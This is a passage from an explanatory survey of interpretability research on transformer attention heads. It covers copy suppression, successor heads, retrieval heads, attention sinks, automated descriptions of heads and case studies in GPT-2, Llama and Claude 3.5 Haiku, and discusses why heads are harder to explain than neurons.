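Induction heads don't always need an exact match. In *HeadVis*, a paper about a tool for browsing what a head does on ordinary text, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhyming sounds. In one poem, the head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before.

To find out why, the researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features, one at each position. The most important feature at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line. It interacted with the line break's feature for a new line after an "ee" sound. In plain induction, the corresponding features would be "the current token is X" and "the previous token was X".

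When the same analysis was applied to the head's output, the most important feature at the attended position was "this token is a line break", which the head turned into "predict a line break". Once the head has found the rhyme, it copies what came next, just as a plain induction head would, so only the QK circuit is fuzzy.

Other heads in the model match pairs of related words, such as words across languages, opposites, or family terms like "aunt" and "uncle". These heads tend to be in the middle layers, while heads in early layers more often need an exact match. A score based only on repeated tokens misses much of this behaviour. The account of the rhyme head is convincing for the example the researchers traced, but they did not measure how much of the head's behaviour it explains.

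### Copy suppression

The head with the most complete explanation is L10H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues named this behaviour *copy suppression*.

They first looked for it in ordinary web text, among the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect. In 80% of the cases they sampled, all three steps were present: the model was already predicting a token from earlier in the text, the head attended to that token, and the head lowered the token's score.

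They then looked for the same steps in the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head's OV circuit would change the output scores if the head attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", and an earlier appearance of such a word is little reason to copy it.

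For the QK circuit, the researchers used the direction for *predicting* each token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The same token had the highest score in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the head might just be matching repeats of the current token. However, the matches were much weaker when the researchers used the current token's vector as the query. L10H7 therefore responds to the token the model is about to predict rather than to the current token.

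To get the 76.9% figure mentioned earlier, McDougall and colleagues restricted the head in two ways. Let $r_j = A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ be what the head adds at position $i$ from position $j$. They kept these contributions for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages. They then reduced each contribution that remained to

$$r'_j = \min\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_j \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}\right) u_j$$

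where $u_j$ is the direction that raises the score of the token at position $j$. After this step, attending to "love" can directly push down the "love" direction but can't do anything else.

| What the researchers restricted | Share of the head's effect that remained |
|---|---|
| Which tokens the head could use | 95.2% |
| What it could write | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The explanation worked best on the predictions that L10H7 affected most. In the 1% of predictions that changed most without the head, the restricted version preserved 88.1% of the full head's effect.

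However, this test uses the explanation only to select which tokens count. It takes the attention weights for those tokens from the head itself, so it doesn't check whether the explanation predicts how strongly the head attends. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicted each token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, even though they left the OV circuit untouched. The figure rose to 61% after adjustments that included counting related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", together. We therefore know more about what L10H7 does to a token than about why it attends to that token.

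The head also makes GPT-2 small less confident, much as the entropy neurons do. Without the head's direct effect on the output, the model goes from slightly overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether the head forms because it lowers confidence or whether that is a side effect of preventing repetition.

### Name movers, successor heads and retrieval heads

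Copy suppression helps explain a puzzling result about the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence in the task described earlier. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name instead.

L10H7 also contributes to this recovery. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses that prediction less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer. A researcher who only removed the name movers and measured the result could have wrongly concluded that they hardly mattered.

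Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each head by passing days, months, numbers and letters through the model's first MLP layer and then the head's OV circuit. A head qualified if, for more than half of the tokens, the next item in the sequence scored higher than any other item of its kind.

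On ordinary text, succession accounted for 38.2% of the total improvement in predictions across the cases where the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B helped. The same head completes acronyms, for example by predicting the letters that follow "Microsoft Test Manager (". In other cases it copies an earlier token or makes a later item in a sequence more likely, though not specifically the next one.

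Retrieval heads copy information from far back in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues described them in 2024 in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document, asked a model about it, and looked for heads that attended to each word of the sentence as the model wrote it out. Fewer than 5% of heads did this. When these heads were removed, the models failed to find the information and made up answers, whereas removing random other heads left retrieval intact.

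### Names that come from tasks

Researchers usually find these heads by choosing a task and measuring which heads affect the answer most. They then name each head after what it does in that task. This work has shown that some heads have roles people can describe, and that roles such as induction and succession recur across models. We can infer little about the typical head from these examples, because researchers chose the tasks for their clear answers and the heads for their large effects.

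A head named for its behavior on one task can get a name that is accurate but too narrow, as L10H7 in GPT-2 small did. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover because it lowered the score of the right name in the "Mary" task. On repeated random tokens, it looks like an "anti-induction" head, because it lowers the score of the token that should come next, more strongly than any other head in the model. Copy suppression explains both results. Name movers predict "Mary" in the first task, induction heads predict the repeated token in the second, and L10H7 suppresses both predictions.

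Heads with the same name can also serve different purposes. In the circuit for the "Mary" task, induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", as induction heads usually do. But later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", rather than to predict the word after it, so that the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Wang and colleagues did not establish how the induction heads' output conveys this position.

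Testing a head on ordinary text can reveal roles that its original task could not. Gould and colleagues found the acronym role this way, and Luger and colleagues found that a head known for measuring line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku also connects the two halves of a year such as 1776.

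## What is found when every head in a model is examined?

Researchers who examine every attention head in a model find recognisable patterns in most heads, and usually several unrelated patterns in the same head. These patterns do not fully explain the heads, because most methods describe either where a head attends or what it copies, and only roughly. Such surveys are rarer for heads than for neurons. In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf listed two works that describe heads in words, compared with four for neurons and ten for SAE features.

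### Ten features for each head

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on each attention layer, using the 64 numbers that each of its 12 heads produces before the output matrix $W_O$ maps them back to the residual stream. A feature's direction $d_i$ therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

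$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If one head's slice has length 0.6, two others have length 0.1 each, and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

For each head, one researcher took the ten features with the largest shares. He looked at the text that activated them, the earlier positions that contributed and the tokens the features promoted, and judged whether the ten were related.

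| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features are related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All but one or two are related | 8 | 5.5% |
| The features fall into exactly two groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| The features are more mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, counting every head outside the first row. They call this a minimum because a head whose ten strongest features are related may have other roles that don't show up in such a small sample.

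The figure could also be too high, because it depends on what counts as related. All ten features of head 5.10 (layer 5, head 10) respond to the topic of a text and promote words that fit it. The researcher counted the head as having several roles because some of the topics were unrelated, but the paper acknowledges that it could be a general "context" head. If the eight heads with only one or two exceptions counted as having a single role, the estimate would fall to 85%. An SAE can also learn misleading features. The survey is good evidence that most heads in this model do several things, but it doesn't establish an exact percentage.

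Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case without using the SAE. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random characters at the end of web links. They wrote test texts for both tasks and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. For most of the other heads, the evidence is one person's reading of ten features.

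The survey also found a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, which are both known as induction heads. The features of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the expected token when one preceding token matched, and more than 0.7 when several did. Head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention there with only one match. When the researchers changed real text so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

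This method identifies features that come mainly from one head, so it misses behaviour that several heads produce together. It also describes what a head writes, but doesn't explain what determines where the head attends.

### Reading a head's operations from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, examined heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS, extends the test that Wang and colleagues used on the name movers to the whole vocabulary. It computes

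$$M = E\, W_{OV}^\top\, U$$

where each row of $E$ is a token's vector and $U$ converts the residual stream into token scores. The entry for a pair of tokens, such as "France" and "Paris", shows how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended only to "France". For most models, Elhelo and Geva first passed the token vectors through the model's first MLP layer.

Because $M$ has billions of entries, they chose 20 relations to look for, such as country and capital, adjective and comparative, or word and first letter. For a relation $R$ with a list of token pairs $D_R$, a head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest-scoring outputs for the first:

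$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(M_s)\,\right]$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10 in GPT-2 and 25 in Llama models. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%, which is a lenient threshold. The GPT-2 list has 43 countries, so a head qualifies if the right capital is among its ten highest-scoring tokens for seven of them.

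In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads (21%) qualified for at least one relation. Few heads pass the threshold by chance. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread, five heads qualified in GPT-2 XL and none in the five other models they studied.

Elhelo and Geva also checked the scores against the heads' behaviour on text such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and the score from the head's output was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.45 for matching a job to a workplace and 0.36 for a word's last letter. They suggest that some heads switch operations depending on the context.

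In a further test, they removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and measured how accurately the model completed prompts that need it. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, with other relations as a control:

| Relation | Intact model | Without its heads | Without random heads | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
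| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

Removing the heads for capitals clearly harms performance on capitals but not on the control tasks, whereas removing the heads for comparatives also harms other abilities. The researchers removed up to 150 heads at once, including some that scored below 15%, so the results support the overall ranking of heads more than the label on any one head.

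MAPS found the name movers and the heads that suppress names in GPT-2 small, along with 25 previously unreported heads that do similar things. It also found additional operations in every previously known head in the comparison, which fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that most heads have several roles. However, of the heads that qualified for at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL and only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B had relations from more than one category, such as both knowledge and grammar.

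Because a fixed list of relations misses any operation not on it, Elhelo and Geva also used a method without one. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose vectors its OV matrix enlarges most, and gave GPT-4o the five highest-scoring outputs for each token. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, maps units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases that human judges checked, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern.

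The 62% figure means that a head's strongest effects have a recognisable theme, not that the theme explains the head. Thirty tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary of about 50,000. The rate fell to between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads may handle information that doesn't correspond to any output token. MAPS leaves out the QK circuit, so it can show that a head turns "France" into "Paris" but not when the head attends to "France".

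Other researchers have searched all heads for a property chosen in advance. *Head Pursuit* (2025) ranks heads by how well they match a set of words, such as colours or numbers. Reversing the selected heads' contributions made the models worse at tasks involving that property. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) covers 50 ways a translation can depend on context, in four models. Testing every head on every kind of dependence would take thousands of runs for even a small model, so the method uses gradients to pick out promising heads. Strengthening the attention of some of these heads improved the translations. But the heads' average attention to the relevant words did not match how well the models performed.

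### Programs that predict where heads attend

Hayes and colleagues used Python programs to predict the attention patterns of 1,664 heads: 144 each in BERT and GPT-2 small, 704 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 672 in Llama-3.2-3B. They ran the models on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language, and recorded each head's attention patterns.

For each head, Hayes and colleagues gave a language model example sentences with some of the strongest attention weights. In one set of examples from GPT-2, nearly every token attended to itself. The language model then wrote a program for the head, and it could use standard tools for identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations. The researchers showed it the program's best and worst cases, let it revise the program once, and kept whichever version did better on new sentences. The final set of programs, one for each head, cost about $150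 to produce.

The researchers then tested whether programs written for other heads would fit each head better. With the best program for each head, the mean intersection over union was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B. An appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit, perhaps because they can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

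The researchers ran the replacement test described earlier on the three other models. Replacing 25% of the heads, starting with the best fits, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. On six question-answering benchmarks, the researchers could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

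As a control, they gave each head a randomly chosen program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that mostly attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced 10% of the heads. The right programs therefore contain information the models need, but for many heads that information may be little more than the instruction to attend to the first token.

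### Attention sinks

An *attention sink* is a token that receives much of a head's attention despite having little meaning. The sink is usually the first token, which in many models marks the start of the text. In BERT, the marker between texts, which Clark and colleagues studied, plays a similar role.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured how common sinks are. If a model has $N$ heads and a text has $T$ tokens, the sink rate is

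$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{h} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i} A^{h}_{i1} > \varepsilon\right]$$

Over 170 prompts, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded a threshold of 0.8 was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter version and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

Sinks make attention patterns easy to predict. If a head gives the first token an average weight of $p$, the one-line program "attend to the first token" scores

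$$\text{IoU} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

For a row of 0.95, 0.03, 0.02, this is 0.95/1.05, the score of about 0.90 mentioned earlier. Any head above the 0.8 threshold gives the program a score of at least 0.67. That is close to the mean scores Hayes and colleagues report for whole models, but they used different text and a smaller Llama model, so we can't calculate how much of their result comes from sinks. They compared their programs with attention to random tokens, to one random position and to all positions equally. A program that always attends to the first token would have been a more informative baseline.

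Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because a head that attends to one copies little, which limits how much information heads mix between positions. In Gemma 7B, an open Google model, they found that changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other positions much more when they left out the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths and found more sinks in the models trained on longer texts, where there is more to mix.

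A head can have a sink and still do something specific. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the start marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe. When it is, the head attends sharply to the apostrophe, whose value vector is large. On text with few apostrophes, the program "attend to the first token" would get an excellent score but miss the one specific thing this head does. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the heads they group under first-token programs occasionally do something else, and some of their programs include such exceptions.

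Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the attention sink in GPT-2 small to the first position rather than the word there. In all layers except the first three and the last, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave the first position an average of 56% of their attention. Erasing the first word's vector did not change this figure, but replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced it to 2%. The first MLP layer turns the first position's vector into a few very large numbers. The resulting key matches a term in the queries that is the same for every token. This explains why so many heads in the model share a pattern, but not how their roles differ.

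Attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is doing nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 models. While the models answered multiple-choice exam questions, they set the outputs of the heads detected on each input to zero. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The size of a head's output was a better guide than its attention to the first token, which missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads. A head can also produce almost no output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors.

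### How much do the programs explain?

The program that fitted a head best was almost never the one written for it. The appendix to Hayes and colleagues' paper gives the figures for two models:

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose best program came from another head | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Mean score of the program written for the head | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Mean score of the best program | 0.61 | 0.67 |

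Part of the reason may be that many heads attend in similar ways and that the language model often writes a poor program on its first attempts, so it makes sense to reuse a good one. But the figures also mean that the best available description of a head rarely came from studying that head. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small set of programs fits most heads, so these programs describe what the heads have in common and little that is specific to any one of them.

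In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs worked no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, the same fraction as in the headline 25% result. On the question-answering benchmarks, replacing and deleting heads had nearly the same effect until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama had been replaced or deleted. So in those two models, 30% to 40% of heads can be replaced without harm mostly because those heads don't matter for the benchmarks.

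The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B are stronger. In both models, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did at every level tested, so the programs capture some of the attention that the models use. Hayes and colleagues don't claim to have characterised any model completely. They attribute most of the loss of accuracy at high replacement levels to the substantial fraction of heads that score below 60%.

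The programs may also fit less well on other kinds of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a code-sharing site. A head that is active mainly on code could appear to attend only to the first token when the text is a simple story. Even a perfect program would predict only where a head attends, not what it copies.

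### Describing a head's strongest directions

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, described parts of both circuits. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions and ranks the pairs by strength:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_n \lambda_n\, q_n k_n^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_n \omega_n\, o_n v_n^\top$$

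The strengths $\lambda_n$ and $\omega_n$ are called singular values. Before scaling, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\sum_n \lambda_n\, (q_n \cdot x_i)(k_n \cdot x_j)$$

If a pair has a strength of 5, and the current position's vector has a component of 2 along $q_n$ while the earlier position's vector has a component of 1 along $k_n$, the pair adds 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 to the score. If either component is zero, the pair adds nothing. In the OV circuit, $v_n$ picks out information at the attended position, and the head writes that information in the direction $o_n$.

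Cho and colleagues took the three strongest directions of each of these four kinds from every one of Llama-3.2-1B's 512 heads. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, so they treated each direction and its opposite separately, which gave 12,288 directions. They then used an automatic pipeline like the ones for neurons, in which a language model described each direction from the 16 passages that activated it most. They tested each description on 28 passages, eight of which activated the direction. Random guessing would get an F1 score of 0.143.

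These are some of the descriptions, shortened. A minus sign marks an opposite direction.

| Head | Direction | Description | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 25 | $q_2$ | Festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| | $k_2$ | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| | $-v_1$ | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| | $-v_2$ | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
| Layer 2, head 11 | $-q_1$ | Years or numbers | 0.96 |
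| | $-k_1$ | The letters "pre" and "post" | 1.00 |
| | $-v_1$ | The start, date or duration of events | 1.00 |

The first head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", apparently adding the information that the pumpkin is a Halloween one. When Cho and colleagues set the strength of the second query-key pair to zero, this attention weakened, as expected from the descriptions. But the same head also has directions that concern "position localization", which the label "Halloween head" would leave out. Cho and colleagues see the ability to give one head several descriptions as a main advantage of their method.

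The scores are much less impressive across the whole model. Cho and colleagues report the distribution of scores but no average, and many directions score zero. They suggest that these directions may have abstract functions that the pipeline can't detect from words in the text. They also warn against relying on the high scores, because other researchers have found that such pipelines can produce plausible descriptions even for random features. Setting a singular value to zero provides better evidence, but they show results for only a few heads.

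A single direction may also have several meanings, and one meaning may be spread over several directions. Each F1 score applies to one direction, so the scores don't show whether a head's descriptions, taken together, predict where it attends or what it writes.

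## Why is a head harder to explain than a neuron?

Neurons and heads both often have several roles, and researchers tend to describe both too broadly. Heads are harder to explain because their behaviour also depends on two positions at once, and their attention to one position depends on what all the others contain. But part of the difference in difficulty comes from tools that researchers designed for neurons and couldn't apply directly to heads.

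### Pairs of positions and pairs of features

On a passage of 100 tokens, a neuron produces 100 numbers. A researcher can colour each token by the neuron's activation and look for a pattern. A head produces 5,050 attention weights, one for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position, and it also adds a vector to the residual stream at each of the 100 positions. HeadVis, the browsing tool that Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any position. The user has to point at the tokens one by one to see where that attention goes.

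Each of these weights also takes more explaining than a neuron's activation. Suppose 50 SAE features are active at the current position $i$ and 50 at an earlier position $j$. The residual stream at the two positions is then roughly $x_i = \sum_a f_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b u_b$, where $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the features' activations and each $u$ is a feature's direction. A neuron's weighted sum has 50 terms, while a head's attention score, before scaling, has 50 × 50 = 2,500:

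$$w_{in} \cdot x_i = \sum_{a} f_a\,(w_{in} \cdot u_a), \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a\, g_b\,(u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b)$$

To explain why a head attended to a position, Kamath and colleagues rank the terms of this expansion by size and read the largest. Biases and the SAE's errors add more terms. In models that rotate queries and keys, the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, which isn't recorded in the residual stream.

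The pairs matter because a feature may have no fixed effect on a head by itself. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and found two sets of heads that compare the colour with the fruit. In the "concordance" heads, "yellow" at the current position and "banana" at the earlier one raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In the "discordance" heads, the signs are reversed. The effect of "yellow" on these heads therefore depends on what it is paired with, whereas in a neuron's weighted sum, a feature of a given strength adds the same amount whatever else is active.

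The number of terms would be manageable if the QK circuit had rank 1. The score would then be one sum of 50 query terms multiplied by one sum of 50 key terms, so a researcher could list 100 numbers instead of 2,500. A gated neuron similarly multiplies two sums. Real heads can have a higher rank. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The heads responsible match a "Mary" feature at the last token with a "token after *Mary*" feature at "Sue". They separately match a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle with the same feature at "Sue". The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak, so the interaction has a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues also found a general bias towards attending to names, and they call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification".

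One experiment suggests that a single pair of directions may capture little about a head. Cho and colleagues represented each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B by its strongest query and key directions. Heads that were close by this measure had only slightly more similar attention patterns than other heads. The researchers suggest that directions in different layers may not be comparable. Another possible reason is that the strongest pair leaves out most of what a head responds to.

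### Two circuits, and competition between positions

Knowing when the concordance heads attend to "banana" explains only half of what they do. Their OV circuits turn information from that position into a "plausible properties of things" feature, which leads to "Yes". The discordance heads' OV circuits produce a "discordant statements" feature, which leads to "No". Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The researchers still don't know exactly which information at "banana" the OV circuits use.

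A neuron also has an input side and an output side, but a single number connects them, which is how strongly the neuron fired. Anyone who knows that number knows exactly what the neuron added to the stream. A head's attention weight determines only how much of the other position's value vector to add, so the same weight of 0.9 on two different tokens can produce unrelated outputs.

The softmax adds a complication that no neuron has, because it makes a head's attention to one token depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose a head gives token B a score of 4 and ten other tokens a score of 0. It puts 85% of its attention on B. If the text also contains token A, with a score of 8, A gets 98% and B gets 2%. In effect, the head attends to A if it is there and otherwise to B. Luger and colleagues don't know how often real heads behave this way, because they have examined only one pair of positions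 at a time. Kamath and colleagues' method gives the scores at every position, but someone has to search them by hand to find which ones kept the head from attending elsewhere.

### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues show in case studies how these difficulties affect actual heads. They looked at what each head does on a broad range of text, then tested their guesses with feature pairs and specially written sentences.

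#### The line-width head

This head is in an early layer, and earlier research had found that it helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. It attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and attends from the second token of a year to the first. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw.

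The researchers checked whether the behaviours differ inside the head or only look different to a person. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was largest, and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. All three sets of vectors formed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. The researchers treat this as only a hint, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention scores.

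Even the simplest behaviour, the one for years, covered fewer cases than expected. Its feature pairs were "the current token is 1" and "the current token is this three-digit ending", which should work for every year up to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This limit had not been visible in the attention patterns or the feature pairs. Neurons can have similar gaps. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, missed "Thursday". Finding such gaps in either component requires testing many inputs.

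#### The answer-selection head

Anthropic's researchers first studied this head on multiple-choice questions. When Haiku is asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, a "correct answer" feature is active at 1945. The head matches this feature with another that is active when Haiku is about to answer a multiple-choice question, and copies the label "B".

But none of the passages that activated the head most contained a multiple-choice question. In some, the model was classifying the sentiment of a text, and in others it was following a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit seemed to copy content from the attended position each time. The QK circuit matched a feature that marked some content as relevant with a feature for being about to produce that content, but the features were different in each case.

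This could be one behaviour or many behaviours with a similar form. The head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, with no clusters. Luger and colleagues also multiplied features by the head's key weights to see which ones the head treats alike. Features that point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream ended up close to the "correct answer" feature, and they too seemed to mean "this is the relevant content". In the same test on the line-width head, the closest neighbours of a year feature were all about years.

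Their best guess is that the head has a single role, but they aren't convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. A description like "attends to whatever is relevant to what comes next" could fit almost any passage after the fact. Without a more precise description, neither a person nor a grading model can pick out the examples that don't fit, so none of the scores researchers use for descriptions would mean much here.

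#### The same-set suppression head

The third head mostly attends between places, but also involves some people and sports teams. The examples contradict the obvious guess that it connects things that belong together. In a specially written sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. In another, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

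Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that list five cities as being in one country, although one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

The head does this through its QK circuit. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about 0.01 for other cities. This lowers the scores of the cities in that country, so the softmax gives the attention to the city outside it.

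This account describes a precise mechanism and scores 98% on sentences written to suit it, but it doesn't explain most of what the head does on ordinary text. Some of the examples in ordinary text have nothing to do with places. In others, the head attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The researchers would have to look more closely at many of the examples to decide whether they fit.

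One of the puzzling examples turned out to fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". Someone reading only the text could not have found this connection, because an earlier head had put the Zambian feature at "a". That head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and copied the information across.

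To test the explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The explanation predicts that a different country will usually attract more attention than the same one, but not how much more, since most countries were far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast.

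Neurons can also respond to information that earlier heads moved, as the entropy neuron for repeated text does. For a head, hidden information can matter at both positions it compares and in the value it copies.

### Can a head have several roles without superposition?

Luger and colleagues argue that heads and neurons can be polysemantic for different reasons. A neuron that fires equally strongly on poetry and on dice adds the same vector to the stream for both, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues count this as superposition by definition. A head, however, can write along many directions. The line-width head could write information about years along one and about word parts along another, and later components could distinguish them using this head's output alone. A head could therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition.

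A small experiment supports the idea that a head keeps things separate when it has enough dimensions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads to find the right item among 16 by matching two hidden variables, and varied how many dimensions each variable needed. The heads kept the components of the two variables apart when the head dimension was at least as large as the total, and represented them in overlapping directions when it was smaller. However, these heads used both variables for the same job, and the experiment concerns queries and keys, while Luger and colleagues' argument is about outputs.

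The claim that a neuron can't be polysemantic without superposition is harder to defend. It depends partly on the definition. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reserves the word for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, and gives a counterexample under that definition. A layer can multiply two numbers using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

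with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A neuron that helps with the first square can fire when either $x$ or $y$ is large, so it appears to have two meanings. Yet the layer represents only two quantities and has no shortage of dimensions. Later layers do need several neurons to recover the product, but not because the layer has run out of space. The post's author had no demonstration of this in a real model, and thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity we see.

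Gated neurons are another exception, because their activations can be negative. Neuron 9005 in Gemma, described earlier, promotes words such as "positive" when its activation is positive and words such as "until" when it is negative. Later layers can tell these two roles apart by the sign, without help from other neurons. So the difference between neurons and heads is better described as one of capacity. The direction a neuron writes in can distinguish at most two roles, while a head in Llama-3.1-8B can write in up to 128 dimensions.

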